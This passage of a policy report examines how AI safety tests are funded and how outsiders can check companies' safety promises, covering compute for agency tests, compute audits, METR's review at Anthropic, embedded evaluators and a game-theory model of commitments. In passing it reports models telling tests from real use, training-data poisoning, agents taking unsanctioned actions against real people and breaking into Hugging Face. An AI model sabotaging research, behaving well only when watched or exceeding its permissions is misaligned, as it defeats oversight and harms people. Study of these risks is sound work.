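The last assumption is the hardest to defend. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) examined whether models working as research assistants would sabotage safety research. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 could tell the institute's tests from real use when asked to. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test could pass 30,000 runs and still be dangerous, and spending another $5 million on the same test would not reveal the danger.

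The price per run is easier to reduce. GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens cost about $2.30 per million on Zero Energy. If a tester can create the tempting situation in 50,000 tokens instead of 73 million, a run costs about 11 cents and all 30,000 runs cost about $3,400. Runs this short can answer questions such as whether a model will lie about a finished task, but they can't test for behavior that appears only after hours of work.

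Testers can also stop a test early. The institute's free software, described in AISI's *Optimal stopping*, ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. It saves much less when the event being tested for is rare. If a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, the software is designed to require more data, because a single success may be what the tester is looking for.

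### Five ways to supply the compute

An agency can get the compute for a test in several ways, and each gives the company a different amount of control.

| Source of compute | Who pays | Who can see the test questions | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the company's model | The company if access is free, otherwise the agency | The agency, and the company unless it agrees not to look | The company |
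| Credits for the company's service | The company | The same as for direct access | The company, unless a contract prevents it |
| Tests that the company runs to the agency's design | Usually the company | Both | The company |
| Model weights in a secure government facility | Usually the government | The agency alone, if company staff stay out | The government, though the company may be able to withdraw the model |
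| The agency's own chips or a public cluster | Taxpayers | The agency, and possibly the cluster's operator | The government |

With direct access, the agency sends its questions to the company's computers, as a customer would. The company decides which version of the model to supply and how much the testers may see. In the sabotage study, the UK institute could read the full chain of thought of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Free access saves the agency money, but the institute would not necessarily have seen GPT-5's reasoning even if it had paid. The news accounts of the Zero Energy test give the price of the tokens but not who paid.

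Credits let an agency plan ahead, but the number of tests they buy depends on the model and its price. At the median cost per run on Zero Energy, $1 million buys about 5,950 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra or about 2,330 of GPT-6 Astra. A credit also costs the company less than its face value if the company's prices include a profit.

If the company runs the test itself, the model never leaves the company's computers and the agency needs hardly any compute. But the agency has to share its questions with the company and rely on the company's records of what happened. This is a reasonable way to repeat a published test but a poor way to ask secret questions about weapons.

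If the weights are placed in a government facility, the problem is reversed and the company has to trust the agency. No published agreement confirms that a company has handed over a frontier model's weights, even for classified testing. The agency would also have to contain the model. The UK institute (AISI) disclosed on its blog that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a routine hacking test there in 2026. It has since tightened the security of its tests. A developer would want to see that record before handing over a model.

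### Isambard-AI and its limits

The UK institute's public computing includes Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol that opened in July 2025. It is part of the AI Research Resource, a group of public clusters that the government runs with universities and hardware companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource*.

The UK government has promised to "guarantee dedicated compute access" for the institute, without specifying an amount. The trade association techUK welcomed the new system for allocating public compute but wanted more detail. The details matter because the institute faces a lot of competition for public compute. The Isambard-AI supercomputer supported about 1,000 projects in its first year, from heart disease to dairy farming, and every call for access attracted more demand than it could meet, according to the University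 of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*.

The institute's projects there show how a public cluster can be used. In one, it worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, to study how much malicious text an attacker would have to slip into a model's training data to plant a hidden weakness. About 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes. In another, it worked with the research group Geodesic to train models from scratch on stories about good and bad AI. Stories about bad AI made the models more deceptive and power-seeking, while stories about good AI made them less so.

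The researchers could not have done either project through a company's ordinary service, because they had to control the training data. But Isambard-AI cannot run a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra unless the developer supplies the weights.

Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so a government agency can test them on a public cluster. The AI Security Institute has tested such models on a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, giving each 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens. It found in mid-2026 that the best open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Testing open models can therefore give an agency an independent view of roughly what the leading models could do half a year ago. That's useful for predicting what criminals will soon be able to run, but it comes too late for a decision about releasing a new closed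 model.

### The missing pledge and the Genesis Mission

No AI company appears to have publicly pledged a specific amount of compute for government testing, and the main voluntary agreements don't include such a pledge. A company can promise an agency early access to a model without promising enough compute to test it properly.

Companies have promised the US government plenty of compute for work other than testing. On October 8, 2026, eleven of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing to the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Department of Energy that applies AI to scientific research. According to MeriTalk, Nvidia pledged $1 billion, the chipmaker AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, with six smaller pledges making up the rest. The 30,000-run test above would cost about 0.2% of the total.

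The pledge is for subjects such as energy, health and space. Neither MeriTalk nor Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, mentions testing the companies' models. The US center's parent agency, NIST, does scientific research, so the center might be able to apply for some of the compute. But it would need to know whether it could use OpenAI's credits to look for dangerous behavior in OpenAI's models.

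The two reports also don't separate AI tools from compute credits, though a software subscription is much less useful to testers than chip time they can use however they choose. They don't explain how most of the companies value what they are giving, when the credits expire, or whether a company can take back what an agency hasn't used.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has given more detail than the others. It will provide up to $50 million in credits over three years to eligible science agencies and their research partners. Researchers submit proposals, and credits for the selected projects go toward existing contracts. This works well for a scientist with a project to describe, but a safety tester may want to keep the project secret and may need to start within days of getting a new model.

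### Company money in the Alignment Project

Companies have contributed to the UK institute's Alignment Project, a fund that pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The fund started in July 2025 with £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026. About a fifth of that total came from OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives its contribution as $7.5 million. Microsoft also contributed, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* does not give the amount. Anthropic, AWS, and public agencies and charities from several countries also back the fund.

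The support includes compute. At the launch, the UK government announced up to £5 million in AWS cloud credits, and AISI can also offer researchers credits for using AI models. Both kinds of credit are for research projects, and the announcements don't offer them for the institute's own tests of new models.

The institute received more than 800 applications for the first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI has said that its money does not influence the selection (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The process supports this, since OpenAI joined after the applicants had applied and is one of more than a dozen backers. If OpenAI withdrew, the fund would be smaller but could continue.

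### Should the tested company supply the tester?

The UK institute's founding paper promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". A company that supplies the compute for its own test can pressure the tester by threatening to withdraw it. Even without a threat, an agency that wants to test the company's next model has a reason to avoid annoying the company.

The token studies suggest that a company could influence the result more quietly by giving testers everything they ask for except enough tokens. Cutting the tokens per task from 50 million to 2.5 million would reduce the best models' measured horizon from 14 hours to 2, and could make a hacking model look much less dangerous. A company might do this unintentionally if it were short of chips during a busy launch.

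There is a good argument for accepting companies' help with testing. The company creates the risk and profits from the model, so it seems fair for it to pay for the test. Drug companies pay fees toward the review of their medicines. Supplying compute also costs a company less than the price it charges customers, and often only the company has the model. If agencies refused all company help, they would have to give up most tests of unreleased models.

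No published case shows a company reducing an agency's compute because of an unwelcome finding. The UK institute published the Zero Energy results while depending on OpenAI for access, which is some evidence of independence. But OpenAI had less reason to object than it might seem, because a model that beats the hardest hacking test also looks impressive to customers.

For ordinary tests, the simplest way to reduce the agency's dependence on the company is for the agency to pay. Even the US center could afford a few thousand dollars per model, and a company would find it harder to present a paid service as a favor. But the agency would still need the company's permission to test an unreleased or helpful-only model, so paying would remove only the smaller part of the dependence.

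A pooled fund would help with larger tests. Several developers would pay into it, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and the agency would choose which models to test and how thoroughly. No company could then stop a particular test by withdrawing its contribution. The Alignment Project shows that companies will put money into a fund whose grants they don't control. But grants for outside research rarely threaten a product launch, and companies might give less to a fund that pays people to find faults in their next model. The fund would also have to buy tokens for a closed model from the company under test, which could refuse to sell.

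Irrevocable credits deal with that problem more directly. The company would commit them before anyone knew the results and could not cancel them because of a finding. To be useful, the terms would have to cover unreleased models, let the agency choose its tests without approval, and limit what the company may read. The company should promise a number of tokens on the newest model instead of a sum of money, so that a price rise doesn't shrink the credits. It would also have to guarantee a minimum speed, because an agency with $5 million in credits that could run only ten attempts at a time would need more than five years to finish the 30,000-run test.

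A promise of "irrevocable" compute credits would have to be in a binding contract, since a company could break it as easily as any other promise if it were only in one of the current memoranda. Even with a contract, a company could delay handing over a model until there was too little time to use the credits.

Agencies don't need the companies' money or permission to publish the token limit with every score and report whether the model was still improving when it reached the limit. AISI recommends this for scientific reasons, but it would also make it easier to spot a company that supplies too little compute. If a model's score was still rising at the limit, readers would know that the test had understated what the model could do, and could ask who set the limit.

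## How outsiders can check the promises

Anyone can check a token limit once a tester publishes it. Companies hold most of the other evidence about these promises. To find out whether a company has kept a promise, an outsider may have to establish four things, each from different records.

| What to establish | Records that would show it |
|---|---|
| The safety team exists and has authority | Payroll, reporting lines, and notes of decisions the team opposed |
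| The company delivered the compute | Logs of which jobs ran on which chips, and for how long |
| The compute went to its stated purpose | The code, data and results of those jobs |
| The company acted on test findings | A dated list of findings, what the company decided about each, and the results of retests |

The size of a safety team is easier to check than its authority. Payroll records could probably settle most of the dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team. Authority is harder to see because it only matters when the team and the executives disagree. The most useful record would be a list of the team's objections and what the company did about each.

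Retesting is important because a company can change a safeguard without fixing the fault that a test found. The tester who found the fault is usually the best one to retest the safeguard, as the UK institute did with OpenAI's biological safeguards.

### Five kinds of evidence

Outsiders rarely get any of these records. This table ranks the evidence they do get from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Who decides what outsiders learn | Main weakness |
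|---|---|---|
| Company statements | The company | They are often vague, and nobody has checked them |
| Leaks and whistleblowers | The employee who speaks | They are irregular and partial, and the employee takes a risk |
| Published metrics | The company, using a method it has described | Outsiders cannot see the underlying data |
| Outside audit of internal records | The auditor, within limits the company has agreed to | The audit ends, and the company may hide or redact records |
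| Continuous access | The evaluator, from day to day | The company can still end or narrow the access |

Outsiders can sometimes learn more from a leak than from a poor metric. Leaks, not published figures, revealed that OpenAI's Superalignment team was getting far less compute than it expected. But outsiders cannot rely on leaks. If a company publishes the same measurement every quarter, outsiders can at least notice when it falls or when the company stops publishing it.

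Leaks may also become rarer. After OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni and two other safety researchers, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed the researchers' account of the firings. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who believe Balesni will be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

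### Scoring the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well an outsider can check companies' promises using only company statements. They turned the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They scored 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

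A company scored 1 on a question if its own public documents showed that it had kept its promise, and 0 if the researchers didn't find enough evidence. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool, and counted only information they had gathered by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple did worst with 13%, or 4 points. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff, so its low score is not very surprising. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

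Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. Wang and colleagues think this commitment was a poor fit for those of the eleven that develop few models of their own.

A zero can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without telling anyone. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that the companies had not promised to publish most of the information. Companies also have a good reason not to describe how they guard their weights, since the description could help thieves.

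High scores are also limited as evidence, because the researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that they could judge each company on what it chose to disclose. Two of the 30 questions are whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams and whether it advances safety research. OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team could not count against it on either, because the accounts came from the press and former staff. OpenAI's score is good evidence that it publishes a lot about safety, but much weaker evidence that it kept its promises.

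The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show a company had complied. They also suggest that companies report what they have done to meet their commitments six months after signing. This would take very little effort and would make a company's silence easier to interpret.

### How a compute audit would run

Published metrics are more exact than statements, but outsiders still have to trust the company's calculations. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its figure of 6% for safety's share of research compute without seeing the company's records. No developer appears to have published an outside audit of such a figure. An audit could use records that large computing clusters already produce, and it would have five main steps.

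1. **Count the chips.** The auditor lists every chip the company owns or rents, using purchase records, leases, cloud bills and visits to data centers.
2. **Collect the scheduler logs.** A scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to chips. Its logs can show who submitted each job, when it started and ended, and how many chips it used.
3. **Add the job labels.** Whoever submits a job labels it with a project and a purpose, such as safety research. The company should fix the label before the job runs, so that nobody can relabel old jobs when a report is due.
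4. **Inspect a random sample.** The auditor reads the code and results of some jobs, and asks the researchers what the work was for.
5. **Reconcile the totals.** The chip-hours in the logs should match what the company's chips could have supplied.

Suppose a company has 100,000 identical chips. Over 30 days they can supply 72 million chip-hours, and the auditor finds the following.

| Use | Chip-hours, in millions |
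|---|---|
| Serving customers | 32 |
| Capability research | 28 |
| Safety research | 2 |
| Idle or under repair | 6 |
| Unexplained | 4 |

Safety's share of the recorded research compute is 2 out of 30, or 6.7%. The unexplained chip-hours are twice the safety total. If all of them went to capability research, safety's share would only fall to 5.9%. The auditor could publish both figures and give the company no credit for safety work it cannot document.

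The auditor should pick chip-hours at random and look up the job that used each one, because a random sample of jobs can easily miss a large mislabeled one. Suppose the safety total comes from 2,000 jobs, and one of them used 600,000 chip-hours to train a commercial model. Without that job, safety's share is 4.7%. If the auditor picks 50 jobs at random, the chance of including that job is only 2.5%. But the job used 30% of the safety chip-hours, so ten randomly picked chip-hours would have a 97% chance of including at least one from it. Financial auditors similarly sample by the dollar, which makes large invoices more likely to be picked.

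A sample is less useful for settling small differences. If 5 of 50 randomly chosen chip-hours are mislabeled, the best estimate is that 10% of the safety total is mislabeled, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 3% to 22%. Safety's share in the example could then be anywhere from 5.2% to 6.4%. Dean and Larsen's proposal to publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects has the same limitation. If 10% of the pool is mislabeled, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If only 2% is mislabeled, the chance is 45%.

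Control Room, OpenAI's system for authorizing research jobs, already provides some of what outside checks would require. An auditor would also need the labels and a right to see the jobs.

### Where a compute audit breaks down

Labels are hardest to check on research that serves both safety and capability. An auditor may find that a job did the work described on its label and still disagree about whether that work counts as safety. Finding out what happened to the results would help. If the company sells a model that it trained in a "safety" job, the auditor should at least ask why the job was not labeled as capability research.

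A company can also hide computing capacity, which makes the share that goes to safety look larger. If the company in the example rented another 10 million chip-hours through a partner and used them all for capability research, the true share would be 5%, not 6.7%. The scheduler logs would not show this, but payments to the partner might.

Electricity bills are useful for checking the company's list of chips in its own data centers. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts. A steady draw of 180 megawatts would suggest that nearly 29,000 chips are missing from the list, although the auditor would have to rule out other equipment as the cause. The bills also can't show what the chips are doing.

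A company can also reserve chips for safety work but barely use them. A safety job might hold 1,000 chips for a day and keep only 100 of them busy. The company could truthfully report allocating 24,000 chip-hours, though the team used only 2,400. Measurements of how busy each chip was would reveal this.

An auditor can use scheduler logs to check how much compute a team like Superalignment used. The auditor would need budget records and emails to find out how much the team requested, because a request that executives refuse never becomes a job in the logs.

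Companies could make it harder to alter the logs undetected. Each day, the company would run its log through a function that produces a short code, and give the code to the auditor. If anyone later changed the log, it would no longer match the code. This would not catch a job that was falsely labeled from the start.

Trade secrets may be the biggest obstacle. A rival with a full set of logs would learn how large a company's training runs are, when they started and which research ideas are getting the most chips. A company could let an auditor read the full logs on its premises and publish only the percentages. But the public would then have to trust the auditor, as it now has to trust the company.

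### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is probably the closest thing so far to an audit of this kind. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research rather than how much compute went to safety, but it needed similar records.

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test results, headcount, training compute and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also received test results for internal models and Anthropic's forecasts for future ones. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

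METR can afford to refuse payment because it is funded by donations, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. But it still needs companies to give it access.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Its main estimate is that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date.

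| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own earlier figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing METR's analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

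METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An outsider with access only to public models could not have made that correction.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. Individual workers can save a lot of time without the whole company speeding up by the same amount, and people answer such polls without much thought.

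The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. The estimate of 1.4 times is also a reason for caution. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models. METR's staff disagreed about the evidence, but most of those on the project settled on a doubling.

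### Comparing the public and private reports

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In a risk report published in August 2026, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

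METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company had plausibly crossed it by July, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how unsure the company was of that guess and how close the guess was to the threshold. Only someone who read both versions could have noticed the omission.

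In May, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risks. METR objected to the report's use of a small staff survey as evidence and to the reasoning based on it. Anthropic then gave METR much deeper access, which is to the company's credit, since it had little to gain from inviting a critic back.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. The report also included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

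Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this result, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Readers would therefore have had good reason to want the analysis.

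Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints the statement.

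That argument is reasonable, and the safety part of it may well be true. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies to which passage. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

Earlier reviews had less of this problem. In February and March 2026, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would misbehave. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* stated that, except where noted, no redactions had been important to its conclusions. How fast a company's research is going, and why, is much closer to its commercial secrets. An audit of compute would come just as close to those secrets, so companies would probably want heavy redactions there too.

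The public would not have to depend on METR alone if another evaluator, or one of the government agencies, saw the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules and reached its own conclusion. That would be especially useful here because METR's own staff disagreed.

Outside checks would also mean sharing company secrets with more people. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but a company might still hesitate to give another organization its most valuable data.

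### The promise of embedded evaluators

In the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed that leading developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", a stronger check than a temporary audit. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops so they could monitor safety practices from inside. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to this. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

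A visiting auditor has to know which documents to ask for, but an evaluator who is at the company all year can read the messages in which staff argue about a launch and see whether the company still follows a rule when it is in a hurry. The company would also find it harder to tidy up in advance. After an early review in 2025, METR conceded that its methods would not have worked against a developer that tried to game them.

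Embedded evaluators would be better at checking promises than at predicting what a model will do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes other researchers with similar doubts. But an evaluator with access to a company's offices and computer systems could usually find out whether it ran the tests it had promised, or gave a team the chips it was promised.

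### What OpenAI has agreed to

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations. It called them the first phase of embedded evaluations.

| Organization | What it will examine | Length and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
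| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

If all six people from Apollo work full time, they will put in about four times as much labor as METR did at Anthropic. Apollo's publication terms are also fairly good. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

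The rule on interviews is a bigger problem. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that executives had dismissed a warning, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep that out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could still tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

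The agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the work but points out that the projects are short, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's project is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

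Balesni saw some of the negotiations before leaving OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, Balesni asked colleagues why they were haggling with outside auditors over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised the auditors employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI presents the agreements as a way of meeting the White House Accord, which only asks companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The agreements plausibly do meet it. But OpenAI made a stronger promise in September and measured itself against this weaker one in November, so outsiders have a reason to write down exactly what it said.

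None of the four projects covers how OpenAI divides its compute. Transluce's work may reveal the most about whether the company acts on test findings. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week project with one of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

### Anthropic's first embedded evaluator

Anthropic said in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. METR's eleven weeks of work do not count toward the promise, since McCandlish said that work was separate and had started well before.

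Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One of them said Anthropic's position seemed to have softened with some evaluators by October 8. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* also describes an existing contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

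Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get used to each other. If that applies to Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty will need the company's approval to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be free of that kind of editorial control. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

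The companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. One idea under discussion is to bar people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That seems fair, although few people have the skills for this work, and the rule would make them scarcer. Another is to have company employees watch the evaluators as they work. This would do more damage, because staff are unlikely to speak frankly to an evaluator while a colleague is listening.

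## What makes companies keep or drop their promises

Outside checks matter to a company's rivals as well as to the public, because a developer will more readily give up chips for safety work if it knows its competitors are doing the same. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman complained that the company was making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

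### Two companies with the same promise

Suppose two companies, A and B, have each promised a share of their compute to safety. Every quarter, each decides whether to keep the promise or quietly move that compute to its next product. The table gives each company's payoff, a rough score for how well it does that quarter, with A's score first.

| | B keeps its promise | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
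| A cuts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do better if both keep the promise than if both cut. But whatever B does, A gains a point by cutting. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps its promise, and 2 instead of 1 if B cuts. The same is true for B, so if they chose only once, both would cut and get 2 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Because the companies choose again every quarter, each can threaten to retaliate if the other cuts. Suppose each keeps its promise until it catches the other cutting, and then cuts for good. Whether this threat works depends on two numbers. The discount factor, *d*, is the value a company puts on a point next quarter compared with a point now. If *d* is 0.9, a point next quarter is worth nine-tenths of a point now. The detection delay, *k*, is the number of quarters a company can cut before its rival notices.

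A company that always keeps its promise gets 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). A company that cuts gets 4 for *k* quarters and 2 in every quarter after that, which adds up to (4 − 2*d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*). Keeping the promise pays at least as well if 3 ≥ 4 − 2*d*ᵏ, which simplifies to:

*d*ᵏ ≥ 0.5

*d* has to be at least 0.5 if the rival notices after one quarter, and at least about 0.84 if it takes four. When the rival is slower to notice, the cheating company earns 4 for more quarters and the punishment comes later, when it matters less.

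Ordinary impatience would rarely make cutting worthwhile. A company that discounts its profits by 3% a quarter has a *d* of 0.97, and should keep its promise even if a breach would go unnoticed for five years. But AI executives may also doubt that the rivalry will last. If they see a 15% chance each quarter that one developer pulls so far ahead that the rivalry ends, *d* falls to about 0.82, and cutting becomes worthwhile if nobody notices for a year. The public took about ten months to learn that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of chips.

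### What the example leaves out

The example has only two companies, but several more are competing at the frontier. With more companies, it's more likely that at least one will cut. The threat of cutting in return also becomes harder to target, because it hurts the companies that kept their word along with the one that didn't. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Dario Amodei's view that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

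In other ways the example is too pessimistic. It leaves out accidents, which can hurt a company far more than the saved chips help it. Suppose cutting safety compute adds a 10% chance each quarter of an accident that makes the company lose 15 points. That risk reduces the payoff from cutting by 1.5 points on average, so a company that cuts alone gets 2.5 points instead of 4, and a selfish company would keep its promise. But its executives have to believe the risk is that high. OpenAI moved compute to safety after its agents broke into Hugging Face, when the danger was no longer hypothetical.

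Promises can also benefit a company by improving its reputation, especially among people it wants to hire. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. This is Anthropic's own account of its influence, but it is plausible because good researchers are scarce. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the tactic but worries that some applicants will name a practice just to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals.

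Existing staff can object or leave. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argued that the departures of safety experts from OpenAI that spring should alarm everyone else, because those experts had given up perhaps the best place in the world to do their work. A resignation warns outsiders, but it also removes someone who would probably have objected to the next broken promise.

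Investors may tolerate caution more than the payoffs suggest. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced that it had delayed training its next model, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors liked the delay, but they don't seem to have punished the company for it.

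### Contracts, boards and investors

If reputation and fear aren't enough, a company can make its promise legally binding. The most direct way is a contract, because the other party can sue if the company breaks it. For example, a company could sign a contract with a government agency to provide a fixed amount of testing compute. The public usually couldn't enforce the contract, so the promise would still depend on the agency being willing to go to court.

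The two companies in the example would have trouble signing a contract with each other. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and a joint limit on training might count as one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. According to ABC News, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. OpenAI doesn't need one for steps it takes alone, but a company that acts alone gets the lowest score in the table.

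A company's own directors could also hold it to a promise. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. This protects directors who keep an expensive promise but does much less to force them to keep it, because the law leaves the balance largely to their judgment and generally lets only shareholders sue over it.

OpenAI's old board formally had unusually strong powers. Most of its members had no financial stake in the company, their main duty was to ensure safe AI, and they could dismiss the chief executive. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, its safety-minded directors lost their seats. In a more modest test of board oversight, the companies that signed the White House Accord aim to have independent board committees meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance, according to CNA. They also committed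 to minimum standards for their internal controls by the same date.

A company takes a bigger legal risk when it misleads investors than when it exaggerates in a blog post. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* scorns Anthropic's safety announcements and points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule or can audit the new one. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on October 26, before it sold shares to the public. Because a false prospectus can bring legal trouble, even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic postponed something.

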